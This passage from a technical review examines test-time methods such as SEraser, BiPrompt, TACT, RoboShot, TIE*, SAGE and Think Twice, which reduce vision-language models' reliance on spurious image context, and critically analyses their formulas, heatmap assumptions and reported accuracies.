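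In this example, the object and the context are at right angles. If their vectors overlap, with a cosine of $c$, then the part of the object that lies along $b$ is lost too. For a text difference of a given length, the largest gap that the object can produce shrinks by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

At $c=0.6$, 80% of it remains, but at $c=0.95$ only 31% does. Each further auxiliary image can remove another direction. Erasing context therefore removes more of the object's signal when the image encoder doesn't keep the two apart.

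Real prompts are less flexible than this. All the classes share one prompt, and the text encoder limits which vectors that prompt can produce, so an exact right angle may be impossible. The image encoder also doesn't simply add objects to backgrounds. The algebra describes what the tuning aims for and what would be lost by achieving it.

### Three sources of auxiliary images

A segmented background is the most precise source of context, but the segmenter adds outside knowledge. Ma and colleagues also tried two sources that don't need a segmenter. They divided the picture into an eight-by-eight grid and used the four corner patches, which usually don't contain the object. They also searched other datasets for the pictures most similar to the test image, excluding any from the classes in question. For a bird, these might be pictures of aircraft, which also appear against the sky.

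They compared the last two on natural photographs. From each dataset they took the five classes on which CLIP did worst and paired each with an easily confused class, giving ten classes per dataset. The table shows average accuracy.

| Ten classes from | CLIP | Corner patches | Reference images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 23.2% | 42.4% | 41.2% | 42.8% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 12.1% | 26.2% | 24.2% | 28.9% |
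| ImageNet-A | 42.1% | 47.4% | 45.4% | 49.7% |

Corner patches did slightly better than reference images on all three datasets, and using both did best. TPT matched the combination on ImageNet-A but not on the other two.

These gains may not come from ignoring the background. CLIP's accuracy on the ten bird species is barely above the 10% expected from guessing, and Ma and colleagues picked half of the classes because CLIP rarely gets them right. CLIP may score some class names too low on every picture. Photographs may share a component $m$ whatever they show, and if $w\cdot m$ isn't zero, $m$ favours one class over another in all of them. An auxiliary image also contains $m$, so making CLIP score the classes equally on that image removes this bias along with the effect of the context.

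An experiment without a segmenter supports the same conclusion. Ma and colleagues cut the whole test image into tiny pieces, shuffled them to make the auxiliary image, and used the intact image in place of the foreground. Worst-group accuracy on spiders and crabs rose from 42.00% to 64.27%. A scrambled beach image keeps its colours but loses the shoreline, and it also contains pieces of the spider. So either sand colour alone accounts for much of the shortcut, or the tuning corrected a general preference for "crab". Using an unrelated photograph as the auxiliary image would help distinguish these explanations, because it would contain the shared component without the sand.

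Ma and colleagues also replaced the corner patches with patches from random positions, which can land on the object. SEraser still beat unadapted CLIP. They explain this by calling the method a soft constraint, meaning that the model should not reach a decision from a fragment, even one of the right animal. If the object covers a quarter of the picture, at least one of four random patches will land on it about 69% of the time. But the test is fairly mild, because each patch is only 1/64 of the picture and seldom shows more than a bit of fur or feather. It is therefore weak evidence about auxiliary images that show the whole object.

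### The camel, deer, spider and crab pictures

For the tests with planted context, Ma and colleagues used Waterbirds and two sets of their own. They doubted that older benchmarks suit foundation models, partly because a model trained on the web may have seen the test images. One of the methods they compared, Alpha-CLIP, did very well on Tiny-ImageNet, but its training had included ImageNet. Their alternative, "shortcut-to-evaluate" or S2E, makes new pictures:

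1. Find animals that the model tends to confuse, such as camels and deer.
2. Note where people expect to see them: camels in deserts, deer on grassland.
3. Swap the surroundings.
4. Write the swapped combinations as instructions for image generators such as DALL-E and Midjourney.
5. Generate the pictures.
6. Discard those that fail preset criteria, for example because the animal is missing.

This solves the problem of leaked test images, at least until the pictures become training data themselves. But every deer is shown in a desert and every camel on grass, so a classifier that called everything in a desert a deer and everything on grass a camel would score 100%. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a model ignores the context or uses it backwards. Waterbirds also includes birds in their usual habitats, and a model that used the background backwards would get all of those wrong.

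### How much SEraser gained

The table gives worst-group accuracy for CLIP with the smaller image encoder.

| Test set | CLIP | Background masked | SEraser, scrambled image | SEraser, segmented background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 40.04% | 51.53% | 48.78% | 65.25% |
| Camels and deer | 66.40% | 87.20% | 67.47% | 91.60% |
| Spiders and crabs | 42.00% | 90.40% | 64.27% | 94.67% |

With a segmented background, SEraser improved results on all three sets by at least 25 points, whereas TPT had lowered them on two. Average accuracy on spiders and crabs was 95.33%, so accuracy must have been high on both classes, and SEraser can't have gained by favouring "spider" everywhere. Average accuracy on Waterbirds also rose, from 67.67% to 78.24%, which a model would not achieve by predicting the opposite of what the background suggests.

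SEraser also beat masking, although both used the same segmenter, probably because a picture with a large blank area is unusual for CLIP, while SEraser classifies the intact picture. The result is also the best evidence for the premise, because it shows that the full picture's vector still contains enough information about the spider for CLIP to recognize it with a suitable prompt.

Segmentation quality matters a lot. Without segmentation, camels and deer improved by only one point. This is consistent with a shortcut that depends more on the desert as a scene, which scrambling destroys, than on its colour.

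After tuning, the model still misclassified a third of the images in the hardest Waterbirds group. The baseline is also less certain than its two decimal places imply. *SAGE* (2025), a paper on choosing prompts, reports 80.4% accuracy on average and 27.5% in the worst group for the same type of CLIP model on Waterbirds, compared with 67.67% and 40.04% in the SEraser study. Choices such as the wording of the prompt can evidently move the baseline by half as much as SEraser's gain, so only comparisons within one study are safe.

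With the larger CLIP encoder, SEraser raised accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds from 32.87% to 58.88%. On BLIP-2, another model that links images and text, worst-group accuracy rose from 28.19% to 34.74%, but average accuracy fell from 57.65% to 55.56%, so at least one other group must have got worse. Masking had a similar effect on BLIP-2, with 35.05% in the worst group and 54.38% on average. A plausible reason for the lower averages is that the erased background had been helping BLIP-2 classify pictures where it matched the bird.

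BLIP-2 had little room to improve on the generated pictures of camels and deer, with worst-group accuracy of 97.2% before tuning and 98.4% after. The animals and settings that mislead CLIP are therefore partly specific to CLIP, and an S2E set built around one model may be an easy test for another.

### BiPrompt and the heatmap

SEraser leaves it to a segmenter or a rule of thumb to find the context. Gupta, Das and Sethi (2026), in *BiPrompt*, try to find it from the model itself, using Grad-CAM, a common technique for drawing heatmaps over images. Grad-CAM was made for convolutional networks, which process an image into a stack of grids, or channels. For a class $c$ with score $y^c$ and a channel $A^k$ with $H\times W$ cells, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, give the formulas as

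$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{uv}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_k^c$ measures how much the class score rises when channel $k$ becomes more active. The map is the sum of the channels multiplied by these weights, with negative values set to zero, so it is positive where the active channels raise the score for class $c$.

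Gupta and colleagues treat the bright regions of the Grad-CAM map as causal. They multiply the picture by the map to get a "foreground" and by one minus the map to get a "background". But Grad-CAM estimates what the model is using, and in a shortcut failure the model is using the context, so the method will go wrong on exactly the pictures that need correcting. If CLIP classifies the spider as a crab, the map for "crab" should be bright over the sand. The "foreground" is then a beach, and the "background" contains the spider. Ma and colleagues had already used Grad-CAM to show that CLIP was focusing on the beach.

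The loss that Gupta and colleagues print has a further problem:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BSE}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x_{\text{fg}})\,\|\,p(y\mid x)\big)-\beta\cos\big(p(y\mid x_{\text{bg}}),\,p(y\mid x)\big)$$

The first term makes the predictions for the foreground and the whole picture agree. According to the text, the second term should make the background's prediction orthogonal to that of the whole picture. But minimising a negative cosine increases the cosine, so for positive $\beta$ the formula pushes the background's prediction towards that of the whole picture.

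Suppose the model gives crab a probability of 88% on the whole picture. A background that gets crab 95% has a cosine of 0.997 with that prediction, and an undecided background has 0.80, so the printed loss is lower for the first. Changing the minus to a plus wouldn't produce SEraser's goal either, because the cosine is lowest, at 0.13, when the background gets spider 100%, not when it is undecided. Two probability vectors are orthogonal only if they put all their weight on different classes, so orthogonality would require a confident but different answer for the background.

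The sign may be a misprint that isn't in the code. The paper also describes SEraser's own loss as comparing predictions on the original and on a randomly erased copy. That would pull the two predictions together, whereas SEraser pulls the auxiliary prediction towards an even split.

BiPrompt's other component adjusts the text vectors. It mixes each class vector with the average over all classes, $\bar t$:

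$$\hat t_k=\alpha t_k+(1-\alpha)\bar t$$

With only two classes, this adjustment can't correct for a class name that starts with an advantage, which is the paper's reason for using it. The difference between the two adjusted vectors is $\alpha(t_1-t_2)$, and if the original vectors have the same length, so do the adjusted ones. Therefore, for any positive $\alpha$, the class that was ahead stays ahead, and only the confidence changes. Waterbirds, camels and deer, and spiders and crabs all have two classes, so any change in the method's answers on these sets would have to come from the "normalization weights" it also updates, which the paper doesn't define.

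BiPrompt's reported scores are still slightly higher than SEraser's. Its worst-group accuracy was 66.6% on Waterbirds, 92.8% on camels and deer, and 95.4% on spiders and crabs, which is 0.7 to 1.3 points better. SEraser's worst-group scores have error margins of 0.8 to 1.1 points, and Gupta and colleagues give none for BiPrompt. More importantly, they state that every adaptation method in these three experiments, including BiPrompt, used SAM to find the background, so the scores on planted shortcuts are not evidence that the heatmap can find it.

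The remaining results are on natural photographs, where BiPrompt averaged 42.4% over the three ten-class sets and SEraser averaged 40.5%. Nobody planted a misleading context in these photographs, so we can't tell from the 1.9-point difference whether the maps found the object.

### How far to trust a heatmap

Researchers can test heatmaps by training a model on a planted shortcut and checking where the heatmap is brightest. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier that learned to associate a white square in the corner with "automobile". It scored 98.0% on pictures with the square and 63.0% on pictures without it. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the square in every picture that had one, so the map showed the shortcut correctly, but BiPrompt would have kept that corner as the causal region. In 92% of the pictures without the square, the brightest point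 was still in that corner.

An example in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) had the opposite result. Its classifier had learned to tell sheep from cows by a coloured patch in the training pictures, so it often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. For one such sheep, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the animal, just as it would for a model that had used the sheep's own features and still misclassified it. One picture is limited evidence, but it is enough to show that highlighting on an object doesn't prove the model based its prediction on that object.

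Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a larger study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, on X-rays and dog pictures. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and confirmed that adding the signal changed the model's answers. They tested four gradient-based maps other than Grad-CAM. These maps could reveal a tag or stripes to someone who knew what to look for, but they worked less well for the blur and sometimes pointed to a signal that the model didn't use. In a trial with 200 participants, none of the explanations helped people who hadn't been told about the shortcut, and test-time adaptation also starts without that information.

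The model's architecture also affects how Grad-CAM can be applied. The CLIP model in BiPrompt is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and mixes information between them at every layer, so its channels aren't laid out in the way that Grad-CAM needs. Anyone applying Grad-CAM to it has to choose which layer to use, how to treat the patches and how to put them back into a grid. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that use Grad-CAM or a similar method on vision transformers, and found that most don't fully specify how they did it. *BiPrompt* doesn't name the layer it uses or the class whose score it differentiates.

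The best check on a heatmap is to cover a region of the image and see whether the answer changes. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, did this with medical models that answer questions about chest X-rays, covering each of 256 patches in turn. For the base version of one model, MedGemma, the correlation between the attention map and the effect of covering a patch was −0.10, so the regions that looked important were, if anything, slightly less important. Grad-CAM did better on two conventional X-ray classifiers, where its maps matched radiologists' outlines more closely than shuffled maps did, so it can be informative on the kind of network it was made for. None of these results comes from CLIP, but they give no reason to assume that CLIP's heatmaps are accurate, and even an accurate heatmap would still mark the sand.

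### When erasing the suspected context goes wrong

Even without a heatmap, the auxiliary image can show the wrong thing. If the spider's legs stretch into the corners of the picture, a corner patch in the two-coordinate example might be $(0.8,\,0.6)$, more spider than beach. CLIP already assigns crab only 60% on this patch, so the smallest change to $w$ that makes the split even lowers crab on the whole picture only from 92% to 88%, and the spider is still classified as a crab. If the patch instead has the same proportions as the whole picture, $(0.6,\,0.8)$, an even split on the patch means an even split on the picture too, so tuning removes the spider evidence that the method was meant to protect.

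Reference images carry a similar risk. The search picks the images whose vectors are closest to the test image's, and a close match may share the object's features as well as its surroundings. If the test image shows a gull in flight, a picture of an aircraft shares the sky but also a body with two outstretched wings. A closer match has a larger overlap $c$, so the tuning removes more of the object. A picture of empty sky would be a better auxiliary image, even though it matches the test image less closely.

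Context is sometimes worth keeping, as Sun and colleagues argued with their medical test. Suppose a blurred bird on a lake has a 60% probability of being a waterbird, judging by its appearance alone and assuming both classes are equally common, and that 90% of the birds on this lake are waterbirds. If the bird's appearance within each class doesn't depend on the lake, combining the evidence gives odds of $1.5\times 9$, or a probability of 93%, whereas a perfectly tuned SEraser would ignore the lake and give 60%.

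The background can also be the right answer, depending on the task. If the class names are "lake" and "forest", SAM will still outline the duck, since it separates objects from their surroundings without using the class names. SEraser would then tune the prompt to give uncertain predictions for the lake and confident ones for the duck.

Shortcuts on the object itself are harder to deal with. If a watermark runs across a cardboard box, the segmenter includes it in the foreground and the corner patches miss it, so erasing the background doesn't remove its influence. If the same watermark makes CLIP mistake a monitor for a carton, CLIP's prediction on the foreground is confident and wrong, and step 4 makes it more confident. An advantage of SEraser's design is that a user could use a crop of the watermark as the auxiliary image, but they would have to suspect the watermark first.

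Even a known shortcut may be impossible to isolate by cropping. In PACS, which shows the same kinds of object in different artistic styles, the style affects both object and background. SEraser raised worst-group accuracy on PACS from 59.08% to 68.73%, while Alpha-CLIP, which was retrained on millions of image regions, reached 73.02%. The background of a sketch is also in the sketch style, so it can serve as an example of that style. No crop of a CelebA photograph can serve as an example of gender alone, because any crop that shows gender also shows the face.

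## Removing context from the embedding, or choosing among prompts

SEraser changes the text vectors so that the context no longer affects the gap between classes. A simpler alternative leaves the prompt unchanged and removes the context from the image vector. This takes no gradient steps, but it still requires knowing which direction in the vector space represents the context.

### Finding the context by altering the input

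Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming*, look for that direction by altering the input in ways that shouldn't affect the label. Their method, TACT, works as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the test input, typically 128 or more. The alterations should change the context and leave the causal features alone.
2. Compute the vectors of the input and all its copies.
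3. Find the direction along which these vectors vary most, using principal component analysis (PCA).
4. Subtract the input vector's component along that direction.
5. Do the same to the class vectors, and average them with the trimmed class vectors from earlier batches.
6. Choose the class whose averaged vector has the largest dot product with the trimmed input.

PCA computes the covariance matrix of the vectors and takes its eigenvectors, which are at right angles to each other. The one with the largest eigenvalue is the direction of greatest variance. With $z$ for the input vector and $e_1,\dots,e_m$ for the top $m$ directions, each of length 1, step 4 is

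$$\hat z=z-\sum_{i=1}^{m}(z\cdot e_i)\,e_i$$

Removing one direction is often enough, according to Liu and colleagues, but some datasets benefit from removing more.

In the two-coordinate spider example, the picture is $(0.6,\,0.8)$, where the first coordinate is shape and the second is beach. The text difference is $(0.04,\,-0.06)$, and CLIP gives crab 92%. If recolouring the sand produces copies at $(0.6,\,0.5)$, $(0.6,\,0.2)$ and $(0.6,\,-0.1)$, only the second coordinate varies, so $e_1=(0,1)$ and the trimmed vector is $(0.6,\,0)$. The gap between the classes becomes $0.04\times0.6=0.024$, which gives spider 92%.

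Now suppose the alterations are crops that cut off the spider's legs, and the copies are at $(0.4,\,0.8)$, $(0.2,\,0.8)$ and $(0,\,0.8)$. The direction of greatest variance is now shape, so trimming removes it and leaves $(0,\,0.8)$, and the probability of crab rises to 99%. Trimming can also make a correct answer wrong. A close-up at $(0.9,\,0.4)$ gives spider 77% before trimming, but gives crab 92% once its first coordinate is removed. PCA finds whatever the alterations changed most, so the choice of alterations decides what counts as causal, as in the theorem about content and style.

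For a single input, step 5 makes no difference. The trimmed input has no component along $e_1$, so removing that component from a class vector doesn't change their dot product. Trimming the class vectors matters only because of the averaging, which also removes some of the directions found for other inputs. In the test on online comments described below, trimming the input alone raised worst-group accuracy from 55.38% to 67.84%, and adding the averaged class vectors raised it to 71.80%.

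### When trimming corrects an error

Liu and colleagues work out when trimming helps in the case of two classes. Let $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ for the true class, and let $\Delta q$ be the difference between the two class vectors. If $\alpha_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are the components of $z$ and $\Delta q$ along $e_i$, the score in favour of the true class has two parts:

$$y\,z\cdot\Delta q=\underbrace{y\sum_{i\le m}\alpha_i\gamma_i}_{s_{\text{top}}}+\underbrace{y\sum_{i>m}\alpha_i\gamma_i}_{s_{\text{rest}}}$$

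The answer is correct if the total is positive. Trimming deletes $s_{\text{top}}$, so it corrects an error if $s_{\text{rest}}$ is positive. In that case, the removed directions alone caused the error. For the spider on the beach, $s_{\text{top}}$ is $-0.048$ and $s_{\text{rest}}$ is $0.024$.

Trimming leaves a correct answer correct if $s_{\text{top}}$ is zero or negative, because the rest must then have been positive. If $s_{\text{top}}$ is positive, trimming removes evidence for the right class. In that case, the paper's guarantee requires that enough causal information remain for an ideal classifier to answer correctly, and that the actual classifier agree with the ideal one about what remains.

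Each of these conditions ensures that $s_{\text{rest}}$ is positive. Since $s_{\text{rest}}$ contains the true label $y$, nobody can check them on unlabelled data. They also leave out the averaging of class vectors over the stream.

### TACT's gains and the choice of alterations

Liu and colleagues tested TACT on five datasets, using ordinary trained classifiers instead of CLIP. They chose the settings using test labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy for CivilComments, a collection of online comments, F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for Birdcalls, and accuracy for the other datasets. The last column is for a version that also retrains the model on TACT's predictions.

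| Dataset | Alterations | Before | TACT | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (toxic or not) | Added sentences that mention demographic groups | 55.38% | 71.80% | 71.98% |
| Birdcalls (species by sound) | Changes that imitate microphone settings | 22.74% | 31.14% | 31.25% |
| Camelyon17 (tumour or normal tissue) | Changes in the colour of the stain | 62.31% | 70.17% | 83.70% |
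| ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) | General image alterations | 41.83% | 43.59% | 48.81% |
| ImageNet-V2 (newer photographs) | General image alterations | 62.97% | 63.33% | 63.44% |

The largest gain was on CivilComments, where the alterations closely matched the shortcut, a spurious link in the training data between toxicity and mentions of certain demographic groups. Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT write harmless sentences about those groups, such as "This is a post about women and men." Adding such a sentence changes which groups a comment mentions but not whether it is toxic. The same demographic categories define the groups in worst-group accuracy, so the alterations target what the score measures. A larger language model, BERT, started at 67.62% and gained only two points, perhaps because it relied less on the shortcut.

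On ImageNet-V2, where nobody had identified the shift, TACT raised accuracy by 0.36 points. The classifier had already been trained with one of the general alterations, which may have left TACT less to remove. Random colour changes lowered accuracy to 61.88%. Colour helps to identify some objects, and Liu and colleagues give the example of strawberries.

A close match between alteration and shift therefore seems to help, although Camelyon17 is a partial exception. A general set of random alterations reached 79.71% there, compared with 70.17% from changing the stain. But this worked only when Liu and colleagues kept the first principal component and removed later ones. Removing the first component alone lowered accuracy, and they suspect that it contained causal features. This resembles the case of the spider with the missing legs. They would not have known to keep the first component without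 labels.

Most of the further rise on Camelyon17, to 83.70%, probably comes from the retraining. Part of the retrained version's objective comes from an older method, SHOT, which reached 80.28% without trimming. Another method, TAST, which learns from similar images, reached 83.01%, and its difference from TACT is smaller than the variation between runs. On ImageNet-R, SHOT scored 48.79%, almost the same as TACT with retraining. The evidence for trimming is stronger on CivilComments, where SHOT's worst-group accuracy fell to 13.93% and Tent's didn't change.

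Someone who knows which alterations to use could also train the classifier with them. On Camelyon17, this gave 74.09% without adaptation, more than the ordinary classifier reached with TACT, and adding TACT raised it to 77.27%. On CivilComments, training with the added sentences gave 64.60%, and TACT raised this to 68.84%, still below the 71.80% that the ordinary classifier reached with TACT.

### Removing a context described in words

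CLIP places images and texts in the same vector space, so one can describe the context in words instead of altering it. The vector for the text "a photo with a water background" should point in roughly the direction that represents water in images.

Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, obtain such texts from a language model. Their method, RoboShot, gives the language model only a description of the task and asks which concepts would be harmful or helpful for it. It removes the harmful concepts from the image vector and strengthens the helpful ones. To remove a concept with text vector $w_a$ from an image vector $x$, RoboShot uses the projection

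$$\hat x=x-\frac{w_a\cdot x}{\|w_a\|^2}\,w_a$$

The result is orthogonal to $w_a$, because $w_a\cdot\hat x=w_a\cdot x-w_a\cdot x=0$. This is TACT's trimming step, except that the direction comes from language. It has the same weakness if the direction is wrong. *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* acknowledges that the vector of a harmful concept also contains other components. For example, the embedding of a text about water may point partly toward waterbirds, since captions mention the two together.

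Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, replace the projection with a shift. Their method, TIE*, starts with a list of possible contexts that the user supplies:

1. Compute a text vector $v_a$, scaled to length 1, for each context, such as a water background and a land background.
2. Assign each image to the context whose text it matches best.
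3. Compute the average component $\lambda_a$ along $v_a$ over the images assigned to that context.
4. Subtract $\lambda_a v_a$ from each of those images' vectors.
5. Classify the shifted vectors with the usual class names.

Suppose lake pictures have an average component of 0.3 along the water direction, and one picture has 0.5. TIE* subtracts 0.3 and leaves 0.2, while RoboShot would leave zero. TIE* moves all images with the same assigned context by the same amount, so their relative positions don't change. It needs a collection of images to compute the average, so it is less suitable than RoboShot for a single photograph.

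Lu and colleagues compare the two operations in a simple model. One number represents the object and another the context. Each is $+1$ or $-1$ plus noise with a variance of 1. Suppose the classifier weights them equally, and the text direction contains one part context and $\alpha$ parts object, so that $\alpha=0$ is a perfect description of the context. The paper's general formula for accuracy then gives these worst-group results, compared with 50% for the original classifier:

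| $\alpha$ | Projection | Shift, with the true context known |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 76% |
| 0.2 | 78% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 71% |

Projection is better when the description is accurate, but its accuracy falls faster as the description gets worse. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' conclusion, although the shortened formula they print for RoboShot doesn't follow from their general one.

On Waterbirds, they also tested TIE, a version of the method that uses each image's true background. The table gives worst-group accuracy for CLIP with three image encoders.

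| Image encoder | CLIP | RoboShot | TIE* | TIE, true backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (smaller transformer) | 41.37% | 54.41% | 61.24% | 71.35% |
| ViT-L/14 (larger transformer) | 31.93% | 45.17% | 61.60% | 78.82% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 35.36% | 26.61% | 34.11% | 52.96% |

The differences between the last two columns show how much wrong guesses about the background hurt the results. If TIE* mistakes a forest for a lake, it subtracts water from a picture that has none, which makes a waterbird in that forest look even less like a waterbird. Labelling the backgrounds of 1,000 training images and training a small network to recognise them brought the ViT-B/32 result almost up to TIE's.

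Both RoboShot and TIE* lowered accuracy on the worst group when used with the convolutional encoder. Lu and colleagues suspect that the text direction for the background doesn't match that encoder's direction for the background.

TIE*'s accuracy also depends on how the context text is worded. With ViT-B/32, its worst-group accuracy ranged from 56.14% when the text was only a label to 67.60% when "A photo with a spurious feature" came before the label. In a test with the larger transformer, very general descriptions, such as "fluid" for water, did worse than specific ones. TIE* doesn't need labelled images, but a user without labels wouldn't know which wording was best.

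The same approach can work when the context isn't a background. Some photographs of benign skin lesions include coloured patches, which a biomedical version of CLIP can use as a shortcut. Using texts about whether a patch was present, TIE* raised worst-group accuracy from 42.21% to 61.11%, compared with 53.30% for RoboShot. On chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the context, TIE* raised worst-group accuracy from 44.83% to 50.22%, but RoboShot lowered it to 32.75%. Removing the wrong part of an X-ray's vector may remove signs of disease.

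### Choosing the template with the largest gap

*SAGE* avoids describing the context at all. It takes 80 general templates, such as "a photo of a", and picks one for each image. For template $j$, with $u_i^j$ as the vector of class $i$ and $v$ as the image vector, it computes

$$\sigma_j=\max_i\cos(v,u_i^j)-\min_i\cos(v,u_i^j)$$

and then classifies the image with the template that has the largest $\sigma_j$. The argument is that a shortcut brings the scores of the right and wrong classes close together, whereas a template less affected by the shortcut separates them.

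A strong shortcut can also separate the two probabilities in the wrong direction. Suppose one template gives the spider picture 0.25 for spider and 0.24 for crab, while another gives 0.22 and 0.27. The first is right with a gap of 0.01 and the second is wrong with a gap of 0.05, so SAGE picks the second because its gap is larger. The paper's proof covers a case like this, since it assumes that the shortcut makes the probability of the true class nearly zero, which would put the wrong class far ahead. The paper then argues that such a shortcut makes the two probabilities almost equal, which doesn't follow from the proof.

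With two classes, the template with the largest gap between scores also gives the most confident prediction, because CLIP's softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. SAGE therefore picks the template with the lowest entropy and shares TPT's weakness. With more than two classes, $\sigma_j$ also depends on the lowest-scoring class, so a template may be chosen because it gives "giraffe" a very low score when the real choice is between a horse and a dog.

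On Waterbirds, SAGE still had the best worst-group average across five models, including ALIGN and AltCLIP, which are similar to CLIP.

| Model | Unadapted | RoboShot | TIE* | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 41.0% | 27.6% | 34.1% | 41.3% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 27.5% | 39.3% | 55.8% | 46.0% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 27.6% | 48.1% | 39.1% | 47.8% |
| ALIGN | 50.0% | 38.3% | 42.2% | 47.0% |
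| AltCLIP | 37.2% | 54.2% | 21.0% | 42.6% |
| Average | 36.7% | 41.5% | 38.4% | 44.9% |

RoboShot lowered worst-group accuracy on two of the five models, TIE* on three and SAGE on one. All three methods lowered it on ALIGN. SAGE leads mainly because it had no large losses, since RoboShot or TIE* beat it on each of the three models that either of them improved. TIE* with the larger transformer scored 39.1% here but 61.60% in Lu and colleagues' tests, which is another reason to compare methods only within one study.

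Part of SAGE's gain comes simply from changing the template. A template chosen at random gave an average of 40.1%, 3.4 points better than the unadapted models, and choosing by the gap added another 4.8 points. Averaging over all 80 templates gave 36.2%. With ResNet-50, however, both the random choice (45.8%) and the average over all templates (48.4%) beat SAGE. The template with the largest gap may have strengthened the shortcut, as in the spider example, but the paper doesn't report the individual choices.

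As further support for its criterion, *SAGE* reports that a template's gap correlates positively with its worst-group accuracy in all five models on CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour and the shortcut is gender. This correlation compares templates by their results over the whole dataset, but SAGE chooses a template for each image separately, and a template that does well overall can still produce a confident wrong prediction for a particular image.

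The five-model average also improved on CelebA, from 75.3% to 80.6%, and on PACS, which contains images in different artistic styles, from 75.5% to 81.9%. The gap therefore seems to carry useful information on these datasets, even though the theoretical argument for it fails.

### Finding the object with a more general prompt

Words can describe the object as well as the context. Lu, Pan and Wang (2025), in *Think Twice*, use a text that is more general than the class names, such as "a photo of a bird.", to find the part of the picture that CLIP should classify. Two of them also developed TIE*. The new method doesn't need a list of contexts or a separate segmentation model:

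1. Compute a vector for each small patch of the image, and keep the patch vectors from recent images in a queue.
2. Use PCA on the queue to reduce each patch vector from 768 numbers to three.
3. Group the patches of the current image into three segments with k-means clustering, which puts similar vectors together.
4. Black out everything except one segment, encode the result, and compare it with the general text. Repeat this for the other segments.
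5. Keep the segment that matches best, and classify it with the actual class names.

Unlike in TACT, PCA here keeps the directions of greatest variance instead of removing them, because differences between patches help to separate the bird from the lake.

The general text is neutral between the classes, since "bird" fits landbirds and waterbirds equally well. It also names the object that matters. For hair colour, the text is "A photo of visible hair."

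The table gives worst-group accuracy with two sizes of CLIP model.

| Dataset | Smaller model | With Think Twice | Larger model | With Think Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.68% | 61.84% | 49.69% | 62.46% |
| CelebA | 78.89% | 81.11% | 82.15% | 83.00% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 88.56% | 90.21% | 81.70% | 89.54% |
| UrbanCars | 16.80% | 22.80% | 6.80% | 58.80% |

None of the eight results got worse, whereas RoboShot, TIE* and SAGE each made at least one result worse on Waterbirds alone, though with different models. In UrbanCars, the class is the type of car, and the background and objects such as stop signs are misleading. The smaller model had trouble separating cars from those objects. The larger one separated them better, and its worst-group accuracy rose by 52 points. So the larger model relied more on the shortcut before adaptation, but it was also better at finding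 the car when given general text describing one.

The rule for choosing a segment is less reliable than it appears from these scores. On Waterbirds, Zawish and Davy used the opposite rule and kept the patches that matched the general text least. The two rules could not both select the bird if the studies had the same segments and scores. The studies compute the match differently, which could matter. *Think Twice* encodes each segment again after blacking out the rest of the image, which limits how much the lake can influence the bird's score.

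The general text can also match the context, as class names do. If a segment full of water matches "a photo of a bird" best, it goes on to the second classification, where the water biases the prediction towards "waterbird".

### Deciding when to remove an attribute

All of these methods correct every input, including those that don't need it. Han, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, study this problem in image search. A search for "a photo of a doctor" may return mostly men, but correcting for gender in every search can make unrelated searches worse.

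Their method first decides whether a query $q$ needs a correction. It finds the best match $y^*$ and compares how well $y^*$ matches the query with how well it matches a set $A$ of examples of the protected attribute:

$$\delta(q)=\mathbb{1}\Big[S(q,y^*)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}S(a,y^*)<0.02\Big]$$

Here $S$ is CLIP's cosine similarity. Suppose the best picture for "a photo of a doctor" has a similarity of 0.26 with the query and an average similarity of 0.25 with texts about men and women. The difference is 0.01, so the correction switches on. If the similarities for a fire engine are 0.30 and 0.14, the difference is 0.16 and the correction stays off.

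The method then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the query encoder so that results with a high reward become more probable. The reward measures how well a result matches the query according to a fixed CLIP model. If the correction is on, the method subtracts a penalty from the reward for results from over-represented groups. For example, if 70% of the results look male, the excess over an even split is 0.2. A result that looks entirely male gets a penalty proportional to 0.2, and one that looks entirely female gets a bonus of the same size. The method resets the encoder after every query.

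The method uses average vectors from a dataset of faces labelled for the attribute to judge which group a result belongs to. The direction it corrects therefore comes from labelled data, even though the queries are unlabelled.

Han and colleagues tested what the switch adds. For age bias, they measured skew, which is lower when the search results represent the groups more evenly, and ImageNet accuracy, which shows how much the correction harmed ordinary classification.

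| Reward | Skew | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match only | 0.604 | 70.41% |
| Match and balance, for every query | 0.149 | 53.98% |
| Match and balance, when the switch is on | 0.151 | 70.36% |

Applying the correction everywhere lowered the ImageNet score by more than 16 points. The switch avoided nearly all of that loss and reduced skew almost as much. Rewarding only a better match made the bias worse than in unadapted CLIP, which had a skew of 0.421. Lowering entropy can similarly strengthen a shortcut.

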